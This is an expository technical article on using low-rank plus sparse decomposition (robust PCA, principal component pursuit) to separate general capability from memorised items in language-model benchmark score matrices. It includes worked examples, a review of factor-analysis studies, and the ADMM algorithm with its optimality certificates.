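# Separating general capability from memorised test items in benchmark score matrices with low-rank plus sparse decomposition

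## Score matrices, general capability and contamination

Developers test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Companies publish the scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare models and track progress. A model may score highly because it is good at the kind of work the benchmark samples, or because its training data contained the test questions and it reproduces answers it would not have found unaided. The second cause is hard to rule out because companies train these models on text from much of the public web, which includes many benchmarks.

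One way to look for contamination is to study many models and benchmarks together. Robust principal component analysis (robust PCA) is a statistical method that splits a table of numbers into a regular pattern and a small number of isolated deviations. If general capability produces the pattern in a table of test scores, and memorised questions produce the deviations, robust PCA would separate the two without anyone inspecting the training data.

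### The table at two levels of detail

A score matrix is a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, compiled one with 84 models and 133 benchmarks from release announcements, technical reports and leaderboards. The columns are correlated. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, explains that a poor model tends to do poorly on everything, and that models that do well in college chemistry usually do well in high-school chemistry too. Smola's largest score matrix covers 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

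Every entry in these tables is an average over many questions, or items. In a finer table, each column is one item and each entry is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. *BenchScope* (2026) uses two such tables, one with 47 models and 12,257 items and the other with 118 models and 12,032 items. A model's benchmark score is the mean of its entries for that benchmark's items, so the score doesn't show which items a gain came from. A rise of 20 points on a 500-item test could come from 100 memorised answers or from a better chance of answering each of the 500 items correctly. Both raise the same single entry in the coarse table, but in the fine table memorisation changes the entries for particular items, while a general improvement changes entries scattered across the whole row.

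### Rank and singular values in a small example

Suppose each model has a single ability, each benchmark has a single loading (how strongly its scores respond to ability), and each score is the product of the two.

| | Benchmark 1 (loading 1.0) | Benchmark 2 (0.8) | Benchmark 3 (0.6) | Benchmark 4 (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (ability 20) | 20 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Model B (ability 40) | 40 | 32 | 24 | 20 |
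| Model C (ability 50) | 50 | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| Model D (ability 60) | 60 | 48 | 36 | 30 |

Eight numbers reproduce all sixteen scores. The rank of a table is the smallest number of such ability-times-loading layers, called factors, that add up to it, and this table has rank one. If the models also differed in, say, coding skill, independently of their general ability, and the benchmarks differed in how much coding they involved, the table would need a second factor and its rank would be two.

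The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the layers for any table M. It writes

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each left singular vector u has one number per model and each right singular vector v has one number per benchmark. All these vectors have length one, meaning that their squared entries sum to one, and the vectors of different layers are at right angles to each other. The singular values σ give the sizes of the layers, largest first, and the number of them above zero is the rank. In the example there is only one, σ₁ = 135. The vector u₁ is (2, 4, 5, 6)/9, which is the list of abilities rescaled, and v₁ is (10, 8, 6, 5)/15, the loadings rescaled. Multiplying 135 × 4/9 × 10/15 gives back 40, Model B's score on Benchmark 1.

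Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the first few layers and drops the rest, which gives the table of that rank with the smallest sum of squared differences from the original. Analysts usually subtract each column's mean first, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos do, so that the first layer describes how models differ rather than their average score. The example skips that step to keep the arithmetic short.

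Now suppose Model B memorises part of Benchmark 3, which raises its score there from 24 to 44. The other fifteen scores don't change. The correct analysis would return the old table plus a single entry of 20 for the increase. Ordinary PCA with one factor instead returns the following, with the clean scores in parentheses.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
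| Model A | 19.3 (20) | 15.5 (16) | 13.7 (12) | 9.7 (10) |
| Model B | 44.6 (40) | 35.7 (32) | 31.7 (24) | 22.3 (20) |
| Model C | 48.4 (50) | 38.7 (40) | 34.4 (30) | 24.2 (25) |
| Model D | 58.0 (60) | 46.4 (48) | 41.2 (36) | 29.0 (30) |

The error has spread along Model B's row and down the Benchmark 3 column. Model B's fitted scores rise on three benchmarks where it had memorised nothing, and its ten-point deficit to Model C on Benchmark 1 shrinks to less than four. Benchmark 3 looks easier for every model. The residual, which is the observed score minus the fitted one, is 12.3 at the memorised entry, so more than a third of the 20 points now counts as capability. Model D has a residual of −5.2 on Benchmark 3, which an analyst might waste time investigating.

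The smearing happens because the fit minimises squared residuals. With the clean table as the fit, the one large residual gives a sum of squares of 20² = 400, whereas the many small residuals of the smeared fit give only 254. Sums of absolute values put the two in the opposite order, 20 for the clean table and 44 for the smeared one, which is why the robust method penalises the absolute size of the deviations. The usual summary of fit does not reveal the problem, because the singular values of the altered table are 139.0 and 15.9, so one factor still covers 98.7% of the sum of squares.

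Candès, Li and colleagues (2009) point out in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* that a single grossly corrupted entry can move the PCA estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For benchmark scores, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) attributes the problem to PCA's implicit assumption that all variation is shared across benchmarks. PCA has no term for errors specific to one benchmark, so they end up in the capability estimates. The latent factor models used in psychology have such a term, but they usually treat the errors as normally distributed. A lone jump of 20 points is so improbable under a normal distribution that it still distorts the fit.

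### Contamination, memorisation effect and task preparation

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found a clear case in Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. One of the training sets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The developers have since fixed this. The overlap alone doesn't show how much contamination raised the model's ZebraLogic score.

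In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) instead define contamination by its outcome, as inflated performance that does not generalise, whatever the cause. They argue that web-scale training sets almost certainly contain some test items, so knowing that items are present is little help in deciding whether to trust a score. That is a fair point, but the aim of analysing scores is to infer a cause from an outcome, so the two need separate names.

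The memorisation effect is the rise in a score that contamination causes and that does not carry over to equivalent unseen items. It is defined by comparison with the same model trained without the items, which usually does not exist. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* with pairs of models trained identically, except that one of each pair also received test items from five benchmarks, some of them up to 256 times. If yᵢ is 1 when the contaminated model answers item i correctly and 0 otherwise, and yᵢ* is the same for its clean twin, the inflation is the average of yᵢ − yᵢ* over the test. Contamination cannot raise the score on an item that the clean twin already answers correctly. Leaked hard items therefore inflate a score more than the same number of leaked easy ones, so a count of leaked items is a poor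 guide to the size of the effect.

Spiesberger and colleagues gave Olmo 3 further training on exact copies of half the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Accuracy rose by 16.6 percentage points on the copied half and by 2.4 on the other half, which makes the memorisation effect about 14 points. Olmo 3's original training data already contained reworded equivalents of every MBPP problem, so the 14 points measure the added effect of exact copies.

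The same treatment had a very different result on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the copied half, and to 87.3% on the half the model had not seen. Deliberate, heavy contamination thus raised accuracy by over 20 points, but the memorisation effect as defined above was close to zero. The model learned something that helped on MuSR in general. It may not have helped much elsewhere, since accuracy on a related benchmark of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%. That is a weak test of transfer, though, because random guessing scores about 24% on that benchmark.

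Task preparation is training on the kind of task in a benchmark, though not necessarily on the benchmark's own items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 models. They found that models trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing power by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. When they gave every model the same extra training on multiple-choice questions from other tests, or on mathematics problems, both gaps fell to half a point.

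Another experiment in the same paper makes memorised items an unlikely explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when the continuation they rated most likely was taken as their answer. An advantage appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's four-option multiple-choice format. Memory of the questions should have helped in both formats. The size of the adjustment is less certain than its direction because it depends on the extra training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that training the same base model on different reasoning datasets can produce substantially different scores.

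There is no sharp border between preparation and memorisation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) imagines two models, one that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K and one that has seen 10,000. The next such problem may still require the first model to reason in several steps, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern. Dekoninck and colleagues deal with this gradation by testing whether a gain extends to reworded versions of the items, to new items of the same kind, or to another benchmark for the same task. The MBPP gain mostly did not extend to new items. The MuSR gain did, but as far as the weak control can show, it did not extend to another benchmark.

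### The hypothesis

The proposal to use robust PCA on test scores amounts to an equation:

M = L + S + noise

The decomposition splits the score matrix M into a low-rank part L, a sparse part S and noise. A few factors per model and per benchmark can reproduce L, S is zero except in a few entries, and the noise covers small errors everywhere. The hypothesis is that L reflects capability and that each positive entry of S is the number of points memorisation added to that score.

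The form of the equation comes from engineering. Candès and colleagues studied it without the noise term, and *Robust Subspace Learning* (Vaswani, Bouwmans and colleagues, 2017) includes it. One example in that paper is a survey in which a few underlying factors govern the truthful answers, while mistakes and typing errors corrupt scattered entries. A score matrix closely resembles this survey, with models as the participants and test questions as the survey questions, except that memorisation pushes scores up, while typing errors can move an answer in any direction.

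A factor model gives reason to expect capability and memorisation to fall in different parts of the decomposition. *Validity*, a chapter in Stanford AIMS Lab's measurement textbook, expresses a model's response to an item as the sum of three terms: ability times its loading, an unwanted influence times its own loading, and a term specific to the item. An influence that affects many items behaves like a second factor, while one that affects a single item stays in that item's specific term. By this logic, a lone memorised benchmark belongs in S, and task preparation belongs in L because it raises scores across whole families of benchmarks.

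Zeng and Papailiopoulos find that their score matrix is approximately rank two. All 133 benchmarks load with the same sign on the first factor, which makes it a general factor, and it ranks models much as their average scores do. The second factor divides benchmarks by domain, and they note earlier work that relates it to task preparation. So even if the decomposition works perfectly, the low-rank part L probably reflects some preparation as well as capability.

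The hypothesis combines two claims. One is the mathematical claim that a procedure given only M can recover L and S. There are proofs that this works under suitable conditions, even though the sixteen scores in the small example would have to determine more than thirty unknowns. The proofs hold whatever the rows and columns represent. Candès and colleagues apply the same procedure to surveillance video, where L is the still background and S is the people walking through it.

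The other, causal claim is that capability produced L and memorised items produced S. No theorem about matrices bears on this, and the scores cannot settle it either because, as the Stanford chapter explains, different causal structures can generate identical data. *DualEval* (2026) fits a model of abilities and difficulties to item-level results, and treats unexpectedly good answers only as possible signs of contamination, leakage or faults in the data.

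Either claim can fail while the other holds. If a marking error gave Model B 20 extra points on Benchmark 3, it would produce exactly the altered table above, and a method that recovered S without error would have found the marking error, not memorisation. In the MuSR experiment, the unseen puzzles gained as much as the copied ones, but in a benchmark-level table, a 20-point gain on one benchmark with no change on a related one is an isolated entry that looks the same as memorisation. An item-level table would distinguish the MuSR gain from the MBPP gain, because the MuSR gain would be spread across all 250 items, while the MBPP gain would be mainly in the copied half.

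An item-level score matrix records a solved task as a 1 regardless of how the model solved it, so evidence about causes has to come from outside the matrix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a programming task whose hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The company's GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which software version had introduced it.

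## How close real score matrices are to low rank

The decomposition works only if the scores that models would earn without contamination are close to low rank. Otherwise, a genuine strength on one kind of test falls outside the common pattern and ends up in the sparse component S with the memorised answers. Real score matrices have a strong common pattern, but published estimates of the number of factors needed to describe it range from two to eight.

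### Testing rank by prediction

Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with 188 models and 316 benchmarks but found only 7.6% of the possible scores. They merged variants of the same model or benchmark, then kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. The resulting 84 × 133 matrix has 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of its cells. Without the merging, near-identical columns would predict each other almost perfectly and make the matrix look closer to low rank than it is.

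SVD needs a complete table, so rank was tested by hiding known scores and predicting them with Soft-Impute. This method fills the gaps with provisional values, computes the best approximation of a chosen rank, replaces the provisional values with the approximation's, and repeats until the values converge. The median percentage error was lowest at rank 2 and rose at higher ranks.

A model may be easy to predict when a closely related model is in the table, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the 17 newest models and predicted each one from the older models and two-thirds of its own scores. Rank 2 was still best on the transformed scale described below, but ranks 1 to 3 did about equally well on raw scores.

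This test finds the rank that predicts best from 2,604 scores, which may be lower than the rank of the full table. Each extra factor adds one number per model and one per benchmark, 217 in all, so including a third factor, even a real one, makes predictions worse if there are too few scores to estimate it. Smola calls a smaller version of the same matrix "estimation-limited", because too few models have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well. Rank 2 is probably best read as the number of factors that the available scores can support.

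### The prediction formula and its error

For their final predictor, BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos first apply the logit transform to each percentage score s:

x = log(s / (100 − s))

A score of 50 becomes 0, 90 becomes 2.2 and 99 becomes 4.6. The step from 90 to 99 is thus slightly larger than the step from 50 to 90, which spreads out models that bunch together near the top of an easy benchmark. They then rescale each column to mean zero and standard deviation one, and predict model m's entry on benchmark b as

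x̂ₘᵦ = x̄ + (x̄ₘ − x̄) + (x̄ᵦ − x̄) + uₘ · vᵦ

Here x̄ is the mean of all known entries, x̄ₘ the mean for the model and x̄ᵦ the mean for the benchmark. The last term multiplies each of the model's two numbers by the benchmark's matching number and adds the products. The fit minimises the squared errors on known entries plus a small penalty on the size of u and v, which keeps models with few scores from getting extreme values. Reversing the rescaling and the logit turns the prediction back into a percentage.

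"Rank 2" describes only the last term. The model offsets can add one to the rank, as a factor on which every benchmark has the same loading, and the benchmark means can add another, as a factor on which every model has the same ability. The total rank on the logit scale can therefore reach four. Ordinary PCA subtracts the benchmark means, so in PCA terms the predictor has up to three factors.

The choice of scale also matters for robust PCA, because L and S have to sum to the score matrix on whichever scale the analyst uses. A memorisation effect of 20 points is 0.8 logits if it lifts a score from 40 to 60, but 1.8 logits if it lifts one from 75 to 95.

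Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested their predictions by hiding half of each model's scores, over many random splits. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. On an updated matrix from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, it was 4.4 points. Some of this error comes from mixing scores from different sources rather than from missing factors. The researchers note that changing the testing software alone can move a score by more than 5 points.

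Some lower figures in the same paper understate the prediction error. In a test on 27 newly released models, the median error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten, but the calculation counts every known score as a prediction with zero error. For a model with 31 scores, the average in this matrix, ten known scores add ten zeros, so the median is only the sixth-smallest of the 21 real errors.

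### What the small complete tables add

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for blocks of the matrix with no missing scores, where they could compute the singular values directly. After subtracting each benchmark's mean, they found the following shares of variance. The third column gives the largest number of components a block of that size can have.

| Models | Benchmarks | Most components possible | First component | First two |
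|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 4 | 4 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 11 | 7 | 7 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 7 | 10 | 6 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 6 | 13 | 5 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

They take these shares as confirmation of rank 2, but the tables are too small to be strong evidence. Once the means are subtracted, six models can differ in at most five independent ways, however many benchmarks they take. Even in a 6 × 13 table of independent random numbers, the first two components would account for about 65% of the variance. The observed 95.9% is well above that, so there is a real common pattern, and most of it lies in the first component. Blocks with so few models or benchmarks can't show whether a larger complete table would need a third or fourth factor.

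Zeng and Papailiopoulos give a similar warning about pairs of benchmarks. GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of web research, have a correlation of 0.99 in their data, but only five models have scores on both. All five are frontier models, and the researchers say nearly any two benchmarks will correlate in such a sample.

### Why other studies count more factors

Earlier researchers looked for factors in language-model scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied the factor analysis that psychologists use on human test results. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that a theory of human cognitive abilities did not fit the scores, and settled on a general factor and a second factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.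 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational scaling laws and the predictability of language model performance*, used principal components to forecast how stronger models would do on new tasks.

Two later studies go into more detail. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, compares both approaches on the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran 60 models on 44 tasks themselves for *From Benchmarks to Skills*.

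| Study | Models × columns | Rule for the number of factors | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 × 27 | Comparison with random tables | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 × 12 | Fit of proposed models | 2 |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 × 7 | Best forecasts of other tasks | 3 |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | 4,395 × 19 | Comparison with random tables | 5 |
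| Maimon and colleagues | 60 × 44 | Eigenvalues above 1, and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Smola, MMLU subjects | 5,452 × 57 | 90% of variance | 2 |
| Smola, nine pooled leaderboards | 118 × 114 | 90% of variance | 8 |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 × 133 | Lowest error on hidden scores | 2 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the rules for deciding how many factors to keep. An eigenvalue measures how much variance a component accounts for, in units of one rescaled column's variance. Parallel analysis compares the table with random tables of the same size and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than chance would produce. With a large sample, this method can detect weak factors. Two of the five factors in the thesis account for very little variance and would be hard to detect with incomplete scores from 84 models.

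The rule of keeping eigenvalues above 1 is looser. A 60 × 44 table of independent random numbers would have more than a dozen such eigenvalues, so some of the eight factors that Maimon and colleagues report may be noise. Their factor for social and ethical judgement looks doubtful, since its strongest loading is only 0.38. But when they dropped a random 30% of the models, they recovered all eight factors nearly unchanged. They don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

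How close a score matrix is to low rank also depends on its columns. Smola's two results use the same 90% rule, but one table covers subjects from a single multiple-choice test and the other pools many kinds of benchmark. Models can differ in more ways across a broader set of benchmarks.

The choice of models also affects how close a score matrix is to low rank. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points across a broad set of models, and an independent leaning towards coding or mathematics has a standard deviation of 5. General ability then accounts for 400/425 of the variance, or 94%. Among models of similar strength, where general ability also has a standard deviation of 5, it accounts for half. The BenchPress matrix runs from Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, to GPT-5.5, so we would expect a dominant first factor.

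Different methods find different factors in the same table. Maimon and colleagues used principal axis factoring, which, unlike PCA, explains only the variance that tasks share. When they repeated their analysis with PCA, the loadings of matching factors had similarities between 0.29 and 0.93, where 1 means identical, and the two methods' model rankings correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73. Several PCA components each depended mainly on a single task. Such components are a problem for detecting contamination, because S is supposed to contain the unusual results on single benchmarks.

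### What the general factor is

The average correlation between columns was 0.56 for Burnell and colleagues, 0.73 for Ilić and Gignac, and 0.64 in the Oxford thesis. Researchers disagree about what the resulting general factor is, and whether the low-rank part L can fairly be called capability depends on what it is.

Ilić and Gignac treat this factor as an ability, which they named "Artificial General Ability" after the general factor in human intelligence tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that its average loading was 0.81 and that it explained 65.6% of the variance (0.81 squared). Zeng and Papailiopoulos put the same factor's share at 85%.

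Zeng and Papailiopoulos also call their first factor general capability. Frontier models score highest on it and small or old ones lowest, and no family of benchmarks dominates it. They extracted the factor from a completed matrix in which a rank-2 model had predicted more than three-quarters of the entries, so some of that regularity comes from the method. As a check, they used only the reported scores, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with the factor.

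The Oxford thesis argues instead that the general factor is a proxy for scale, measured by parameter count. In its standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and model size predicted that factor fairly well (R² = 0.47). A second analysis included size explicitly and applied a logit-type transform to the scores. Three factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%, then replaced the dominant one, and the thesis takes this as evidence that the general factor was illusory.

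The thesis's own results undercut this argument. The dominant factor also broke up in a version that used the transform but not size, with almost the same split of 41%, 37% and 14%. A better test is to remove the effect of size from each subtask directly, and this lowered the average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size here means parameter count, which leaves out the amount of data and computing power used in training, so a fuller measure of scale might lower the correlation further.

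The factor could correlate perfectly with model size and still be a capability. If larger models are more capable because they are larger, any good measure of capability will track size. The thesis says that its model does not support causal conclusions.

A more sceptical view is that the general factor only summarises the correlations. When all columns of a table correlate positively, the first principal component must have the same sign on every column. The shared sign therefore adds no information beyond the positive correlations, which can arise without a single ability. If ten unrelated skills vary equally among models, and each benchmark score is the sum of six skills picked at random, two benchmarks will share 3.6 skills on average. Their average correlation will then be 0.6, close to the reported figures. With enough benchmarks, the first component will account for roughly 60% of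 the variance, even though the table has rank ten and the example includes no general ability.

Accurate prediction of missing scores is compatible with all three views, so it does not favour the first. Suppose a model scores g + d on coding tests and g − d on mathematics tests, where g is general ability and d is a leaning towards coding. The same model can be described by a coding ability c = g + d and a separate mathematics ability m = g − d. Both descriptions give the same predicted scores, but only the first includes a general factor. The factors of any low-rank table can likewise be recombined without changing the predicted scores.

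Methods with no common factors also predict about as well as BenchPress. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores on each benchmark from up to seven of the benchmarks most correlated with it, using a separate regression for each. The median error was about 4.7 points, although this method could predict only about 85% of the hidden scores. GPT-5.5 also had a median error of 4.7 points when given the scores of five similar models with all names removed. Benchmarks that fitted the rank-2 pattern well were not clearly easier to predict than others, but removing a benchmark's closest correlates made its scores harder to predict. Much of BenchPress's accuracy may therefore come from similar benchmarks rather than from a factor common to all benchmarks.

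The thesis also tested prediction by hiding one subtask at a time, estimating capabilities from the other 18, and using them to predict the scores of the highest-scoring fifth of models on the hidden one. Its own model had an average squared error of 1.16 on the transformed scale, against 1.47 for principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant and most of it came from one subtask. Predictions from model size alone were much worse, with an error of 3.56. The result for size is evidence against the claim that the general factor is only parameter count, but it does not rule out the other interpretations.

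Comparisons with human judgement have also been inconclusive. Maimon and colleagues compared their results with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two models. Across 13 models, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ranking, compared with 0.28 for the PCA version. A plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation than either, at 0.86.

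Any regularity in the scores helps predict them, including one that comes from contamination shared by several models. To learn what causes the pattern, researchers have to change the models and test them again. The factor structure changes when every model gets the same fine-tuning before the test.

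## How principal component pursuit splits a matrix

The decomposition requires a low-rank matrix L and a matrix S with few nonzero entries. Searching for this split directly is infeasible because ten contaminated scores could occupy about 8 × 10³³ different sets of positions in an 84 × 133 matrix.

### The objective

Principal component pursuit (PCP), the method that Candès and colleagues analyse, replaces the two counts with two sums:

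minimise ‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = M

The nuclear norm ‖L‖∗ is the sum of L's singular values, and ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of S's entries. The weight λ is a positive number that the analyst fixes in advance.

Rank counts the singular values above zero, while the nuclear norm adds them up. The nuclear norm is convex, as is ‖S‖₁, so a split that no small change can improve is the best one. *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (2007) explains why these two sums are the natural substitutes for rank and the number of nonzero entries. Among matrices whose singular values are at most 1, the nuclear norm is the largest convex function that never exceeds the rank. The sum of absolute values has the same relation to the number of nonzero entries when all entries lie between −1 and 1. The sum of squared singular values would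 not work, because it equals the sum of the squared entries whatever the rank.

The earlier 4 × 4 example, in which Model B gained 20 points on Benchmark 3 by memorisation, shows how the objective ranks different splits. With λ = 0.5, the splits have the following objective values.

| Split | ‖L‖∗ | ‖S‖₁ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean table in L, the 20 points in S | 135 | 20 | 145 |
| Everything in L | 155 | 0 | 155 |
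| Ordinary PCA fit in L, its residuals in S | 139 | 44 | 161 |
| Everything in S | 0 | 513 | 256.5 |

The correct split is the cheapest of the four. A proof that no other split is cheaper follows below.

### What λ does

λ is the price of one point in S. To see what a sensible price is, take an n × n table in which every entry is 1. Its only singular value is n, so putting it in L costs 1/n per entry. A table with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere has a singular value of 1, so putting that in L costs 1 for the one entry. If λ lies between 1/n and 1, the even pattern is cheaper in L and the isolated entry is cheaper in S. The value 1/√n is the geometric mean of the two limits.

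Candès and colleagues use λ = 1/√max(n₁, n₂) for a table with n₁ rows and n₂ columns. For an 84 × 133 table this is 0.0867, and the two limits are 0.0095 and 1. The formula doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, because multiplying the table by ten multiplies both terms of the objective by ten. It also doesn't require knowing the rank of L or the number of spikes, although the theorem behind it restricts both. Candès and colleagues chose this value for its simplicity from a range that their proof allows, and they report that doubling it gave slightly better-looking results on one of their videos. An analyst of test scores would therefore benefit from checking whether the flagged entries stay flagged after a moderate change in λ.

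### The algorithm

General-purpose convex solvers can handle PCP only for small tables, with up to about 100 rows and columns. Lin, Chen and Ma (2010) developed a faster method in *The Augmented Lagrange Multiplier Method for Exact Recovery of Corrupted Low-Rank Matrices*. It moves the requirement L + S = M into the objective:

‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁ + ⟨Y, M − L − S⟩ + (μ/2)‖M − L − S‖²

Y is a table of multipliers, one per score. The term ⟨Y, M − L − S⟩ is the sum of each multiplier times the mismatch at the same position, and the last term is μ/2 times the sum of the squared mismatches. The best L has an exact formula when S and Y are fixed, and so does the best S when L and Y are fixed. The algorithm alternates between these two steps, which makes it a case of the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM).

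Both formulas use the operation shrink(x, t), which moves x towards zero by t and stops at zero. With t = 5, it turns 20 into 15, −8 into −3 and 3 into 0.

```
input: score matrix M with n1 rows and n2 columns
λ ← 1 / sqrt(max(n1, n2))
μ ← n1 * n2 / (4 * sum of |entries of M|)
S ← 0,  Y ← 0
repeat
    U, σ, V ← SVD of (M − S + Y/μ)
    L ← U * diag(shrink(σ, 1/μ)) * Vᵀ        shrink the singular values
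    S ← shrink(M − L + Y/μ, λ/μ)             shrink the entries
    Y ← Y + μ * (M − L − S)                  update the multipliers
until size(M − L − S) ≤ 0.0000001 * size(M)
return L, S
```

The size of a table here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The choice of μ and the stopping rule come from Candès and colleagues, but their preprint misprints the thresholds in the two shrinking steps as μ and λμ. The correct thresholds are 1/μ and λ/μ, as in Lin and colleagues and in *Randomized Matrix Decompositions using R* (Erichson, Voronin and colleagues, 2016). The latter also describes a ready-made function, rrpca(), with the same default λ.

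In the 4 × 4 example, 1/μ is 128 and λ/μ is 64. The first pass shrinks the singular values from 139.0 and 15.9 to 10.8 and 0. No entry of M − L reaches 64, so S stays all zeros, and Y carries the large mismatch into the input of the next pass. On the second pass, the singular value of L returns to 139.0, and L is exactly the smeared table from ordinary PCA. Its residuals then build up in Y. On the third pass, Model B's score on Benchmark 3 is the first entry to cross the threshold, and 2.0 points go into S. Further passes converge to the clean table in L and a spike of 20 in S.

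A larger μ speeds up the later passes, so Lin and colleagues multiply it by 1.6 whenever S has nearly stopped changing. Multiplying it on every pass is risky because, as they prove, the method may miss the minimum if μ grows so fast that the sum of 1/μ over all passes stays finite. The output would still satisfy L + S = M in that case. On a surveillance video of 200 frames, the fixed-μ version took 806 passes, while the version with increasing μ reached a visually similar result in fewer than 50. Each pass on an 84 × 133 table is quick enough that there is little reason to increase μ.

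The choice of solver also affects how easily an analyst can identify the true nonzero entries of S. In Lin and colleagues' simulations, their method nearly always found the right number of nonzero entries, whereas an older method, accelerated proximal gradient, often left many small values that should have been zero. An analyst who treated every nonzero entry as suspected memorisation would get false positives with the older solver.

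### Checking that a split is optimal

The final Y makes it possible to check the result. Suppose that no singular value of Y exceeds 1 and no entry of Y exceeds λ in absolute value. Then every split of M into some L′ and S′ satisfies

⟨Y, M⟩ = ⟨Y, L′⟩ + ⟨Y, S′⟩ ≤ ‖L′‖∗ + λ‖S′‖₁

No split can have an objective value below ⟨Y, M⟩, so a split that attains this value is optimal. A table Y used to prove optimality in this way is called a dual certificate.

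Write the SVD of L as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are the singular vectors. A certificate for L and S has to meet two conditions:

- Y = UVᵀ + W, where UᵀW = 0, WV = 0 and the largest singular value of W, its spectral norm, is at most 1.
- Y equals λ at each positive entry of S and −λ at each negative one, and lies between −λ and λ everywhere else.

Candès and colleagues show that L and S are the only optimal split if three further conditions hold. The spectral norm of W must be strictly below 1, and the entries of Y outside the support must lie strictly between −λ and λ. The third condition is that no nonzero table with all its nonzero entries on the support has the form UAᵀ + BVᵀ, because one could not tell from the data whether such a table belonged in L or S.

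### One spike in an 84 × 133 matrix

Let every entry of L be 1, as if 84 models had the same score on all 133 benchmarks, and let S have one positive entry. L has one nonzero singular value, √(84 × 133) = 105.7, and every entry of UVᵀ is 1/105.7 = 0.0095. The certificate UVᵀ + W has to equal λ = 0.0867 at the nonzero entry of S, so W has to be 0.0773 there.

The conditions UᵀW = 0 and WV = 0 mean that every row and column of W sums to zero. We can achieve this by spreading −0.0773 evenly over the other 132 entries in the spike's row, and again over the other 83 entries in its column. The remaining entries then need a tiny positive value to balance their own rows and columns.

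| Position | Number of entries | W | Y = UVᵀ + W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 1 | 0.0773 | 0.0867 |
| Rest of the spike's row | 132 | −0.0006 | 0.0089 |
| Rest of the spike's column | 83 | −0.0009 | 0.0085 |
| Everywhere else | 10,956 | 0.000007 | 0.0095 |

Every row of W is a multiple of every other, so W has rank one. Its only singular value is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

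‖W‖ = 0.0773 / √((83/84) × (132/133)) ≈ 0.078

This is far below 1, and every entry of Y away from the spike is far below 0.0867. A table with a single nonzero entry can't be the sum of a table with constant rows and a table with constant columns, so the last condition holds too. PCP therefore recovers the table of ones and the spike exactly.

W and Y don't depend on the spike's size s, so the result is the same for a spike of one point or 50. Moving one point of the spike from S to L reduces the sparse penalty by only 0.0867 and adds almost 1 to the nuclear norm. Multiplying L by 50, so that every model scores 50%, doesn't change the certificate either. A downward spike needs a slightly larger W, with a spectral norm of 0.097. In this example, any λ between about 0.0095 and 1 would work.

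The same construction proves that PCP solves the 4 × 4 example exactly, but by a much smaller margin. The spectral norm of W is 0.39, and the largest entry of Y outside the support is 0.482, just under the limit of 0.5. That entry belongs to Model D on Benchmark 1, which have the highest ability and the highest loading, so UVᵀ is already 0.44 there. Uneven abilities and loadings in a small table make the conditions for a certificate harder to satisfy. This is why the theorem that guarantees recovery for many spikes at once assumes incoherence, meaning that the singular vectors are spread over many rows and columns.

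Both examples are free of noise. Real scores have small errors everywhere, and because PCP requires L + S to equal M exactly, those errors end up in L or S.

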